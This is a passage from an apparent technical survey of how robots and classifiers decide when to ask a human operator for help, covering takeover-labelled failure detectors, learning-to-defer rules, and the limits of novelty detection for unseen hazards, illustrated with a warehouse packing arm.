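A fixed pre-takeover window has to label every moment as either failing or normal, including those when even the operator was unsure. Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026) leave out these uncertain moments in *ValueFormer*, where a two-armed robot makes sandwiches from six ingredients. They label the robot as failing from 1.5 seconds before a takeover to 3 seconds after it starts, ignore the period from 5 to 1.5 seconds before the takeover, and label earlier moments as normal.

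For the caught box, the failing label would start at second 38.5, and the program would leave out seconds 35 to 38.5. The corner catches at second 34, so only the first second of the arm pressing on it would still count as normal behaviour.

Sa and colleagues first trained the detector on mistakes people had marked by hand, then added labels from takeovers. The takeover data came from 134 runs with 333 takeovers, and they held back 24 of those runs for testing. They set both versions of the detector to raise false alarms on 5% of normal frames.

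| | Hand-marked mistakes only | With takeover labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Mistakes flagged before the operator took over | 35% | 95% |
| Typical lead over the operator (median) | 1.2 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

The TimelyDAgger tests used average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve. Part of the increase in average precision is expected, because the detector was trained on takeover labels and the correct answers in the test also came from takeovers. The lead time is more convincing, since it was measured from the recorded start of each takeover.

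Although the detector leads the operator by 2.4 seconds, Sa and colleagues report that its predictions lag the true failure by several seconds, so it does not give early warning of the mistake itself. False alarms could also be a burden. The detector checks twice a second, so a typical 73-second run contains about seven falsely flagged frames. An alert requires several suspicious frames in a row, which should make false alerts rarer. All the results come from one task at one station.

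### Other ways to decide when a human is needed

*AIM*, the gate in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, labels actions rather than moments. It learns a value that should be high when a human would step in. Training pushes this value towards −1 for the human's actions and towards +1 for the policy's own action in the same situation, if that action differs enough from the human's. Training also spreads high values back to earlier steps, so that the robot can ask for help before it makes the mistake.

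In a driving simulator, after 2,000 steps of expert involvement, AIM's policies succeeded in 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger. However, the expert was a trained program, not a person, and it stepped in whenever its action differed enough from the robot's, which is the rule AIM assumes. People may follow a different rule, since in the *Q-OIL* study they tended to step in when progress stalled.

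*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) detects failures without training on takeovers. It compares the whole run so far with each demonstration and measures the distance to the closest one. It flags a failure when that distance exceeds a limit, which it sets from successful runs and adjusts after missed failures and false alarms. On four real tasks, such as folding a towel, the detector averaged nearly 95% accuracy, with failed and successful runs counting equally. In a separate comparison on hanging up a mug, it scored 80%.

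Comparing whole runs makes the detector less sensitive to a single odd moment, but the detector then reacts only once the run has visibly gone off course. Yu and colleagues found that it could be late to detect subtle early failures and could raise a false alarm when the robot was merely slow to complete a grasp.

Takeover records can also help the robot recover without asking for help. In *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the robot estimates how close it is to success and checks whether that estimate keeps rising. When progress stalls for several steps, it finds the most similar situation in a memory of past interventions and steers towards a promising state that the robot reached later in that earlier run. A person can still take over if this fails. On five real tasks, people controlled the robot for 14.6% of the steps during training, compared with 34.3% under the method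 that UniIntervene builds on.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, also let the robot ask a question. The policy proposes ten plans, a world model predicts their outcomes, and a vision-language model describes each outcome in words and compares it with the instruction. The researchers calibrate this comparison on 80 examples so that it should keep the correct options at least 85% of the time. If one outcome fits, the robot acts. If several fit, it asks what the person meant, for instance which of two bins the cup belongs in. If none fits, it asks the person to take over.

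Two further models are then trained on the takeovers. One predicts how the human's action differed from the policy's, and the other is a classifier that predicts when to apply that correction. The classifier's label is 1 while the human was in control and 0 otherwise, so it learns which situations people handled, not which ones came just before a takeover. When it predicts a takeover on later runs, the robot applies the correction to half of its proposed plans and leaves the other half unchanged, in case the correction makes things worse.

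On the cup task, people steered for about 6% of each run on average, compared with 10% under HG-DAgger and 16% under EnsembleDAgger. A question counted as only one step of human effort. After the robot learned the corrections, its success rate with ambiguous instructions rose from 65% to 80% (13 to 16 of 20 runs), which could easily be chance. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the 85% target also assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are accurate.

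Applying a learned correction makes sense for a jam that the operator has cleared fifty times. It is much riskier if the classifier misclassifies a hand in the carton as another jam, because the arm would try to free a box when it should stop.

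## Deciding whether the human would do better

In the *Q-OIL* study, nearly a third of takeovers left the robot further from its goal, yet training a gate on takeovers, failures or novelty means assuming that the human would do better than the robot. Research on classifiers offers a precise rule for when to hand a decision to a person who also makes mistakes, which is to do so when the person is more likely than the classifier to be right about that case. Learning to defer trains a classifier to make this comparison, so it addresses whether help would improve the outcome.

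The rule is easiest to understand in a task without movement. Suppose the packing arm's camera system classifies each item as fragile, sturdy or likely to leak, and the category determines where the item goes in the carton. The system can instead send the picture to the operator, who picks the category.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a declined case cost c, and let p be the probability of the most likely class. Answering then costs 1 − p on average, so the classifier should decline when

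1 − p > c, or p < 1 − c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If c is 0.2, the system answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and declines in between. The system gives the same answer at 0.88 as at 0.96, so a program can learn where these regions lie without estimating every probability exactly.

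The cost c has to cover everything that follows when the system declines, including the operator's time and mistakes. Chow's rule uses the same c for every case, so it treats the operator as equally reliable on all of them. A fixed threshold on doubt or risk makes the same assumption.

### Comparing the two chances of being right

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty for deferring with the human's actual error on each case, an approach they called learning to defer. They showed that the older method is the special case in which the human's expected error is constant. In their example, a model that detects skin cancer is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. The model should still answer on these if the doctor is even worse at recognising them. If the doctor is good at recognising some other illness, the model should pass those cases to the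 doctor more readily than its own uncertainty suggests.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the rule exactly. A classifier h answers some cases, and a second function r, the rejector, sends the others to the human. With y as the correct label and m as the human's answer, the share of cases that the whole system gets wrong is

L(h, r) = E[ 1(h(x) ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 0) + 1(m ≠ y) · 1(r(x) = 1) ].

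Each 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The loss is lowest when the classifier always picks the most probable class and the rejector defers if

P(m = y | x) ≥ max_k P(y = k | x).

The left side is the human's chance of being right about an input like x, and the right side is the probability of the most likely class. Both depend only on what the model can observe, although the human may have more information, such as a second camera view.

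Take three items on the packing arm's conveyor:

| Item | Probability of the best class | Operator's chance of being right | Chow's rule with c = 0.2 | Comparison with the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear glass bottle | 0.95 | 0.98 | Model answers | Operator answers |
| Box with a torn label | 0.60 | 0.95 | Operator answers | Operator answers |
| Item wrapped in grey film | 0.55 | 0.40 | Operator answers | Model answers |

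The operator does worse than the model on the item in grey film because the operator sees only a picture of a grey lump, while the model also gets a reading from the scales. Out of 100 such items, the model would misplace 45 and the operator 60. Chow's rule would send all 100 to the operator, which would take up the operator's time and cause 15 more mistakes. A gate that measures only the robot's uncertainty would do the same.

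The rule so far ignores the operator's time, so it sends the bottle to the operator even though this raises the chance of being right by only three percentage points. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, add a penalty for asking. The system then defers only if the human's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than that penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, the model keeps the bottle and the operator still gets the torn label.

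### Training the classifier and the rejector together

The loss L counts mistakes, so it changes in jumps and gives a training program no gradient to follow. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth loss whose minimum leads to the same decisions. Each training example needs an input x, the correct label y and the human's answer m. The network produces one score for each class and an extra score for deferring. A softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If q_k is the share of class k and q_d the share of deferring, the loss for one example is

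ℓ = −log q_y − 1(m = y) · log q_d.

The first term, the ordinary classifier loss, raises the share of the correct class. The second raises the share of deferring, q_d, but only if the human was right. In that case the two terms compete, because the shares have a fixed total. After training, the system defers if q_d is at least as large as every class share.

Let e be the human's chance of being right about an input. The average loss is lowest when

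q_k = P(y = k | x) / (1 + e) and q_d = e / (1 + e).

All the shares have the same denominator, so they rank in the same order as the original probabilities. Suppose the three classes have probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 for the item in grey film. With e at 0.40, the class shares are 0.39, 0.21 and 0.11, and the deferral share is 0.29. The first class has the largest share, so the model answers. If the operator were right 70% of the time, the class shares would be 0.32, 0.18 and 0.09, the deferral share would be 0.41, and the system would defer.

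An engineer could also train the classifier alone, train a second model to predict when the human is right, and compare the two. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any pattern, this leads to the same rule. Mozannar and Sontag show how it can fail when the classifier is simple. In their example, the classifier can only draw a straight line between classes, and the data contain a small group and a larger one that the human classifies perfectly. If the classifier is trained alone, the line with the fewest errors overall probably separates neither group well. Training it together with the rejector makes it possible to leave the large group to the human and fit the line to the small one.

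The packing arm's classifier would then concentrate on items the operator finds hard. It would also be worse at the items left to the operator than a classifier trained alone, which matters if nobody responds when the arm asks for help.

### Why the probabilities have to be right

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that a human with a predicted 70% chance of being right is in fact right in about 70 cases out of 100. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found a flaw in the softmax version. Rearranging the formula above gives the predicted chance that the human is right as

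e = q_d / (1 − q_d).

For the item in grey film, q_d/(1 − q_d) is 0.286/0.714, which recovers the human's 0.40 chance of being right. But the softmax can produce a q_d above one half, and the formula then gives a probability greater than 1. In one simulation, the human was right 75% of the time on five kinds of picture and 20% of the time on five others. The predicted chance that the human was right exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test pictures.

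Verma and Nalisnick fix this by training a separate yes-or-no output for each class and another for whether the human will be right. Each output lies between 0 and 1, and the outputs need not add up to 1. In the same test, the average gap between the human's predicted and actual accuracy fell from 7.58 to 3.01 percentage points, even though they had first capped the softmax version's impossible values at 1. On hate speech, galaxy photographs and skin lesions, the new version was about as accurate as the softmax version, or more so.

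A badly calibrated system can still defer correctly if it identifies the best option. But miscalibration can cause wrong decisions when asking carries a penalty. Suppose the model has a 55% chance of being right, the operator has a 60% chance, and the penalty for asking is 0.1. The gain of 0.05 is too small to justify asking. If the system overestimates the operator's chance at 70%, it calculates a gain of 0.15 and asks anyway.

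Chow's rule also depends on accurate probabilities. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, it no longer gives the best balance between errors and declined cases when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and a separate threshold for each class does better. The packing arm could have a stricter threshold for items that may leak if its model tends to be overconfident about them.

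### When plain confidence is enough

Learning to defer requires a record of the human's answers, which takes time to collect, so it helps to know when an engineer can do without one. Jitkrittum and colleagues studied this with pairs of trained models, where a small model can pass a case to a second model in place of the human. Deferring whenever the first model's confidence is low works as well as the best possible rule if the second model is equally likely to be wrong on every case. More generally, it works this well if, of any two cases, the second model would help more on the one where the first model is less confident.

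They describe three situations in which confidence alone fails, and tested each on photographs:

- The second model is a specialist. They trained it on every dog photograph in a large collection but only a few per cent of the rest. Confidence alone sent it many pictures of other things, on which it did worse than the first model.
- Some labels are random. Both models are then reduced to guessing, and passing the case on wastes effort.
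- The mix of cases changes. Both models trained on many pictures of some classes and few of others, then met all classes equally often. The larger second model coped better with the rare classes, but the first model's confidence did not reveal this.

In all three, a small network trained to predict from the first model's outputs when the second would do better gave higher accuracy for the same number of referrals. When the second model had seen 8% of the other photographs, its advantage became harder to predict, and the small network learned patterns that did not hold on new pictures. If the second model's mistakes are unpredictable, a learned rule can do little better than confidence. The change in the mix of cases involved only classes that both models had trained on, and Jitkrittum and colleagues left inputs of an entirely new kind to future work.

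Training a rejector is therefore less useful if the operator is equally good at clearing every kind of jam. It is more useful if the operator clears ordinary jams easily but has trouble with transparent bags, which barely show up on the screen. With only a few hundred takeovers to train on, however, the rejector could easily treat a few chance failures as a real weakness in the operator.

### Operators who differ

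A rejector trained on one warehouse operator may be wrong about another. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) trains a system to adapt to people it has never met. The system summarizes a new person's skills from a small set of cases they have already answered, along with the correct answers. To supply these cases, a new operator on the packing line might label 50 stored pictures before starting a shift. One version gives more weight to past cases that resemble the present one, so a person who is poor overall can still get the cases they are good at.

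The experiments used everyday photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, with ten simulated experts in training and five new ones added for the test. The method was more accurate than a system that modelled the average expert, and its lead grew as the experts' skills differed more.

When the adaptive system had no past answers from a person, it decided almost 99% of the cases itself. Tailor and colleagues consider this safe, which is reasonable when the classifier is good and mistakes do little harm. But a packing arm that stopped asking for help because it had no data on a new operator would be unsupervised on that operator's first day.

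The pool of people can also change during the day. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the system learns as cases arrive and the list of available experts changes. After each case, it receives feedback only on whether the option it chose was right. The main result limits regret, the system's total loss minus that of the best single rule chosen in hindsight. Over T decisions, expected regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), so average regret per decision shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/3). At that rate, making the average ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as many decisions. If one option stands out almost completely in every case, the growth slows to √T, and 100 times as many decisions are enough.

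Dang and colleagues also ran the method on 100,000 news stories with three simulated experts, whose availability and areas of knowledge changed over time. The method kept choosing experts who were mostly right about the stories they received.

The system must sometimes choose at random to discover who has become good at what. In the version with the T^(2/3) guarantee, it chooses at random in 10% of cases by the thousandth decision. That is harmless for sorting news, but a robot near a person cannot safely choose at random between stopping and carrying on. The guarantee also requires the sequence of cases to be fixed in advance, so that no decision affects which case comes next.

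### Operators who tire

Even one operator's reliability changes over a shift. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy mammograms fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. They make the human's side of the comparison depend on time:

defer at time t if P_t(m_t = y | x) ≥ max_k P(y = k | x).

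A recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, uses the time and whether the human's recent answers were right to estimate how reliable they are now. Mou and colleagues tested it on sequences of 50 photographs with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. It raised accuracy over that of a rejector that ignored time, from 90.4% to 93.7% for the annotator who changed most and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the one with the smallest gain. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar improvements, though the smallest was too uncertain to count as one. The method also did better on hate speech and on chest X-rays, though the X-ray test used a simulated radiologist whose tiredness the researchers had exaggerated.

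Most of the gain came from learning the human's usual pattern over time. Withholding all feedback on the human's answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 percentage points on the photographs. Feedback helped more when the human departed from the pattern, for example during an unexpected drop in accuracy.

The system gets that feedback only on cases it passes to the human, so if it stops deferring to a tired person, it gets no evidence that they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. They also warn that giving the model more cases when the human seems unreliable weakens human oversight if the model is wrong. On the packing line, the night operator would get fewer calls because they answer routine questions more slowly or less well, although even a tired operator would know to stop the arm if a hand were in its way.

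### What changes on a robot

A robot's action determines what it faces next, whereas a classifier's answer to one picture has no effect on the next picture. Comparing the robot's and the human's chances of success at a single moment can therefore lead to the wrong decision about whether to ask for help.

Suppose a box has caught on the edge of the carton. The operator would save it 95% of the time, and the arm would free it alone 70% of the time. The simple comparison says to ask. But the arm could also try first and ask only if it fails. If a failed attempt does no damage, the operator can still save 95% of the remaining boxes, and the total is

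0.70 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.985,

which is better than asking at once. If a failed attempt crushes the cardboard and the operator can then save only 40%, the total is

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.82,

and the arm should ask immediately. The starting probabilities are the same in both cases, and the decision depends on whether the arm's mistake can be undone.

Help also takes time to arrive, so what matters is the operator's chance of success at the moment they take over. If the operator needs three seconds to respond and the arm keeps pressing until the cardboard buckles, that chance is 40%, lower than the arm's own 70%. If the arm can stop and hold the box still, the operator's chance stays at 95%. The value of asking therefore depends partly on what the robot does while it waits.

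The data are also harder to get. In a classification dataset, every example has a correct label, so an engineer can check both the model's answer and the human's. A takeover record shows either the robot's result or the operator's at each moment, but not both. Operators may also step in mainly where they expect to succeed. If an operator clears 90 of the 100 jams they attempt and skips the ones they can't reach with the joystick, a rejector trained on the record will predict a 90% success rate for the unreachable jams too.

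Finally, some errors are irreversible. The loss L counts every mistake as 1, but Mozannar and Sontag's general version allows a different loss for each outcome. Suppose a warehouse counts an injured hand as 10,000 spoiled boxes. If the arm has a 0.1% chance of striking a hand by carrying on and a 0.01% chance if it stops and asks for help, the expected losses are 10 boxes and 1 box. Asking is worthwhile even though both chances are tiny. But the rule can select that option only if the model can distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance for an accident that has never appeared in its records.

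### An asking policy for an exploring robot

The closest robot counterpart to learning to defer is Jiang and colleagues' exploring robot. It maps unfamiliar ground by itself, and a remote operator can help by marking a point for it to drive to. Its model predicts both how far the robot would get alone and how much it would achieve after help, using the robot's recent movement, the newly explored area, a local map of obstacles and the time since it last called for help. The model learned offline from 134 stored episodes in simulated tunnels with narrow passages, junctions, dead ends and rough ground.

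Because calls affect what happens later, Jiang and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning, which estimates the total future reward of asking and of carrying on. The robot takes whichever option has the higher estimate. The rewards are:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The explored area grows during a step | +1 |
| The explored area does not grow during a step | −1 |
| The robot asks, a human helps, and the area grows by Δ | 1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) |
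| The robot asks and a human helps, but there is no progress | −1 |
| The robot asks, nobody helps, and it makes progress anyway | −1 |
| The robot asks, nobody helps, and it stays stuck | +1 |

With Δ in square metres, a gain of 0.1 gives a reward of about 6.2, and a gain of 5 gives about 10.9. Almost any progress after help is therefore rewarded heavily, and further progress adds little. The human also gets credit for progress the robot would have made alone. If the robot asks for help just before it would have freed itself, and the operator marks a sensible point, the request looks like a success.

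The two added predictions partly make up for this. The network has to learn them alongside the reward estimates, so it has to retain information about both the robot's progress on its own and the value of human help, although the predictions themselves do not decide when to ask. The target for the robot's own progress comes from periods when it was not following a human's instructions. The target for help comes from the area explored after a human stepped in, so it has the same flaw as the reward. The finished policy called for help most often when the model predicted that the robot would make little progress on its own, and in those situations it called more often as the predicted value of help rose.

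Jiang and colleagues compared the policy with several alternatives on new simulated maps. Models fitted to the behaviour of 27 people stood in for skilled and novice operators and responded to every call at once. The table gives the average area explored:

| How the robot decides when to ask | With skilled help (m²) | With novice help (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: stuck or exploring nothing new for some seconds | 199.0 | 189.7 |
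| Thresholds on the two predictions | 218.6 | 205.4 |
| LinUCB, which considers only the immediate reward | 224.3 | 205.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without the two predictions | 220.2 | 198.6 |
| Full policy | 232.0 | 217.0 |

The full policy, which combined planning ahead with the added predictions, did best with both kinds of operator. Reinforcement learning without the predictions did worse than LinUCB, so planning ahead was not enough by itself. Simply applying a threshold to each prediction was not enough either.

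Replaying 40 randomly chosen situations with and without help gives much stronger evidence that help made the difference than measuring progress after a call does. With help, the robot explored an average of 7.7 more square metres (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). However, the replay did not test whether the policy asks for help in the situations where it is worth most. The two runs of each situation also started from closely matched but not identical conditions.

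In the 20-person trial, each participant supervised a Spot robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions. They also had to check objects the robot had detected, so they could not watch it all the time.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Reported workload | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

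With the learned policy, the robot explored 14% more than with the fixed rule, and participants received 37% fewer alerts. The differences in trust were small enough to be chance. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the fixed rule scored slightly higher on trust because it responded to things people could see, such as the robot standing still. Recovery after an alert took 11 seconds with the learned policy and 14 with the fixed rule, a difference that could also be chance.

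At success rates of 63% and 47%, these counts work out to roughly 6.7 successful alerts per session under the learned policy and 8.0 under the fixed rule. Unsuccessful alerts fell from about nine per session under the fixed rule to four under the learned policy. More successful alerts therefore can't explain why the learned policy explored more. It may have alerted people at more useful moments, or left them with more attention for the alerts that mattered.

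The simulated comparison assumed that operators answer immediately, but real operators may respond late or ignore a call. Most participants were novices, and the real robot worked in only one environment. The reward measures explored area and has no term for damage or injury, so a packing arm trained the same way would learn to ask for help when that gets more boxes packed. The trial logs were not sufficient to compare results by type of failure, so a good average could hide a kind of failure for which the robot seldom asked for help. The results also do not show how the robot would respond to a kind of failure absent from its 134 training episodes.

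## What past takeovers can and cannot say about a new hazard

Two warehouses could have the same packing arm and identical takeover records. Every takeover was for a jam or a drop, and nobody ever put a hand near a moving gripper. In one warehouse, the gripper can break a finger, so the robot should call for help as soon as a hand enters the carton. In the other, a skin sensor stops the gripper before it touches anyone, so a call would only waste the operator's time. The records don't show that the sensor exists, because it has never triggered.

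Any method that trains a gate on these records produces the same gate in both warehouses. When a hand appears, the gate either asks for help in both, which is unnecessary in the harmless warehouse, or carries on in both, which is a mistake in the dangerous one. Choosing at random doesn't avoid the problem. If the gate asks with probability p, it errs with probability 1 − p in the dangerous warehouse and p in the harmless one. These add up to 1, so the gate is wrong at least half the time in one of the warehouses. Using a larger network or adding records of another thousand jams would not change this.

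Unlabelled video of hands wouldn't be enough either. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied programs that learn from labelled examples in one setting and unlabelled examples from another. They proved that such a program can fail in the new setting even when each input has the same correct answer in both. A popular remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new setting. The paper describes pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data in which this remedy greatly improves the results on one task and ruins them on the other.

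*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) gives a version of the argument that includes losses. The agent has nobody to ask. At each of T steps, it either follows an existing policy or abstains, which earns 0 and reveals nothing. In the good world, following the policy always earns 1. In the bad world, it earns 1 − L‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the situation's distance from familiar ones and L is how fast outcomes can worsen with that distance. Suppose T is 1,000, L is 0.1 and every situation is at distance 1,000. The agent then loses 99 if it acts once in the bad world and gives up 1,000 if it never acts in the good world. It can't tell the worlds apart until it acts, so its average loss over the two is at least 49.5 whatever it does.

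Being able to call an operator helps the packing arm, because the operator knows which warehouse it is in. A needless call wastes a minute and a missed one may lead to someone losing a finger, so the arm should ask whenever it is unclear from the records whether it needs help. But to recognise those moments, the gate needs an assumption that links new situations to old ones. An engineer can supply one directly, for instance with a rule that the arm stops for any hand. That protection comes from the engineer's knowledge of hands, though, and covers only the dangers the engineer thought of.

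### Similar situations, similar responses

The most natural assumption is that what was safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call this local generalization. Let μ(x, y) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the robot takes action y in situation x, and let π(x) be the action that a human mentor would take there. For any two situations x and x′, they assume

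|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the change in safety from using the mentor's answer for x′ when the robot is in x. The right side is a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

Whether this holds in a useful form depends on how the program measures distance. Suppose the operator let the arm carry on past a brown cardboard flap, and now a hand in a brown work glove is in the same place. Stopping would certainly avoid an injury, and carrying on would avoid it half the time. If the two images are 0.1 apart, L has to be at least 0.5/0.1 = 5. With L at 5, two images only 0.2 apart could differ completely in how dangerous an action is, so each answer from the operator applies only to scenes almost identical to the one they saw. If the program described scenes in a way that put images of hands far from images of cardboard, L could be much smaller.

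A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), defends the assumption with a medical example. Spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a good description of the case would treat the two spots as dissimilar. The robot doesn't need this description explicitly, but it needs to measure how far the present situation is from the relevant past ones.

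Without local generalization, a rare danger could be almost anywhere. The 2024 paper proves this with an example in which one mistake is fatal and the mentor follows a very simple rule, taking one action inside a single small interval and the other action everywhere else. If the interval could be in any of 10,000 places and the robot asks about 100 of them, it has a 99% chance of missing the right one.

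### Whether new dangers look new

Most novelty scores also depend on a new danger looking unfamiliar to a network trained on old data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training does not require such networks to learn the features that would set the new danger apart. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector that measured distance in the classifier's internal features scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from the familiar images, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier could sort its training images without learning the features that distinguish a dog from a cat.

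Large networks trained on ImageNet had similar trouble. A simple classifier trained on the internal features of both familiar and new images, labeled as such, still couldn't fully separate the harder collections. Some of the necessary information was missing from the features, and some was buried among irrelevant ones. Keeping only the most useful features raised the distance-based detector's score by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one collection of new images made detection worse on others. To choose the features, an engineer would therefore have to know in advance what kind of novelty to expect.

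A hand in a carton is also an awkward case because the carton, the box and the gripper all stay in view when a worker reaches in. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) describes existing methods as detecting new objects by the absence of familiar features, and here few are absent. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) reports that such detectors consistently miss anomalies whose new features the network doesn't capture well. Its method reduces these misses by also looking for parts of the observation that familiar features can't explain. *COSTARR* instead recovers information that the network has learned to give little weight, which also improves detection. Both methods would probably help with a hand, but neither paper tests its method on a robot.

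### Future cases drawn like past ones

Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, provided that future cases come from the same source as past ones. Suppose an engineer keeps 99 takeovers out of the training data, notes the gate's risk score just before each, and sets the threshold at the tenth lowest score. If the next case that needs a takeover comes from the same source as those 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order. It falls below the threshold only in the ten lowest places, so the gate has a 10% chance of missing it. This holds even if the score is a poor measure of risk, but the robot will then ask for help needlessly more often.

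The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the cases would not change their probabilities. A case involving a hand breaks this condition if it follows 99 cases of jams and drops. Its score need not be equally likely to take any rank among theirs, and if hands always score below the threshold, the gate misses all of them.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so it offers little protection against rare dangers even when the condition holds. Suppose a hand is the reason for one takeover in 100. A gate that misses every hand and 9% of the other cases misses 9.9% of all cases, which is within the promised 10%. The 85% target that Yuan and colleagues set with their 80 examples has the same limits. Some newer methods drop the condition and adjust the threshold after each error. This can keep the long-run error rate near its target even when circumstances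 change, but the first error could injure someone's hand.

### Familiar or new, safe or dangerous

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline to answer. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model can't recover the right answer, even if it has seen many similar cases. For example, clear plastic film might hide whether a box has caught, so the same image sometimes comes before a jam and sometimes doesn't. More records of such images would not help, although a second camera might. Novelty rejection applies when a case is too unlike the training data, and adding records of similar cases does help.

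The survey also notes that a separate filter that checks cases before they reach the model typically handles only novelty, because ambiguity shows up in the model's own output. A gate therefore needs access to the policy or classifier to catch both. Even then, four situations call for different responses:

| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Looks familiar | A box goes into a carton as usual, and the arm rightly carries on | A jam, which the records cover, or a gloved hand that resembles a cardboard flap, which they don't |
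| Looks new | A supplier changes the pattern on its cartons, and novelty rejection causes a needless ask | A bare arm lies across the carton, and novelty rejection calls the operator |

The gloved hand is the hardest case because neither novelty rejection nor ambiguity rejection catches it. The scene resembles the training data, so its novelty is low. The model classifies the hand as cardboard with high confidence, so its ambiguity is low too. A rejector that compares the robot's chance of success with the operator's also misses the hand, because it learned both estimates from scenes with real cardboard.

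Some familiar-looking dangers are visible in the camera image but missing from the network's features, and better features could capture them. Other dangers are not visible in the image at all, such as a damaged battery inside a box that looks exactly like any other. No gate that relies on images can distinguish that box, so the arm would need a different sensor.

Asking about everything that looks new catches the bare arm, but it can also produce so many needless calls that the operator stops checking them carefully. Suppose the packing arm handles 5,000 boxes a day and 2% of them look new because of a different label, a wet carton or the evening light. The operator then gets 100 calls a day. If a new danger turns up once in 50 days and the gate flags it, only one call in 5,000 is useful, and the operator may let the robot continue out of habit when that call comes. ThriftyDAgger's novelty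 test keeps the number of calls within a limit, but it ranks scenes by how strange they are, so new cartons can use up the allowed calls before a hand appears.

The calls should become rarer as the operator's answers make more scenes familiar, but this takes longer when scenes can differ in more ways. If the gate needs one answer for every combination of features, and each feature has ten distinguishable levels, three features require 1,000 answers and ten require 10 billion.

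### Asking for help when mistakes are irreversible

Plaut, Zhu and Russell worked out when a robot can both avoid disaster and gradually stop asking. At each of T steps, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, such as a crashed vehicle or a serious medical error. The chance of getting through all T steps without one is the product of the chances at each step. The agent's regret is how far it falls short of the mentor:

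R = ∏ μ(x_t, π(x_t)) − ∏ μ(x_t, y_t),

where y_t is what the agent does at step t. They want regret to approach zero as T grows, and they also want the share of steps at which the agent asks to approach zero.

This is much stricter than the usual goal in learning theory, which is for the average error per step to shrink. Suppose the packing arm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident at each step. After 10,000 steps, its chance of having avoided one is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. The agent also never learns how close it came to disaster, because its only feedback comes from the mentor's answers.

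The first result is that if the mentor's behaviour can follow any pattern, every agent that asks for help at a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Local generalization alone does not prevent this. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and learning which is safe in one section gives the agent no information about any other.

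With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L equal to 1, the agent learns the answer for at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it acts wrongly in about 450,000 steps. A wrong action has an average chance of disaster of only 1 in 40,000, because both actions are almost equally safe near the edges of each section. But over that many wrong actions, the agent's chance of avoiding disaster falls to about e^−11, or less than 1 in 50,000.

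The positive result adds a second condition: the mentor's behaviour must be simple enough for a program to learn if mistakes were harmless. More precisely, the mentor's policy must come from a known set of policies that can't fit arbitrary patterns of answers. For some such sets, the situations the agent meets must also not be too concentrated in a few places. Plaut and colleagues then give an algorithm that works as follows:

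1. The agent keeps a list of candidate policies, with more weight on those that have agreed with the mentor.
2. At a small share of steps chosen at random, it asks the mentor and updates the weights.
3. At other steps, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action that policy proposes.
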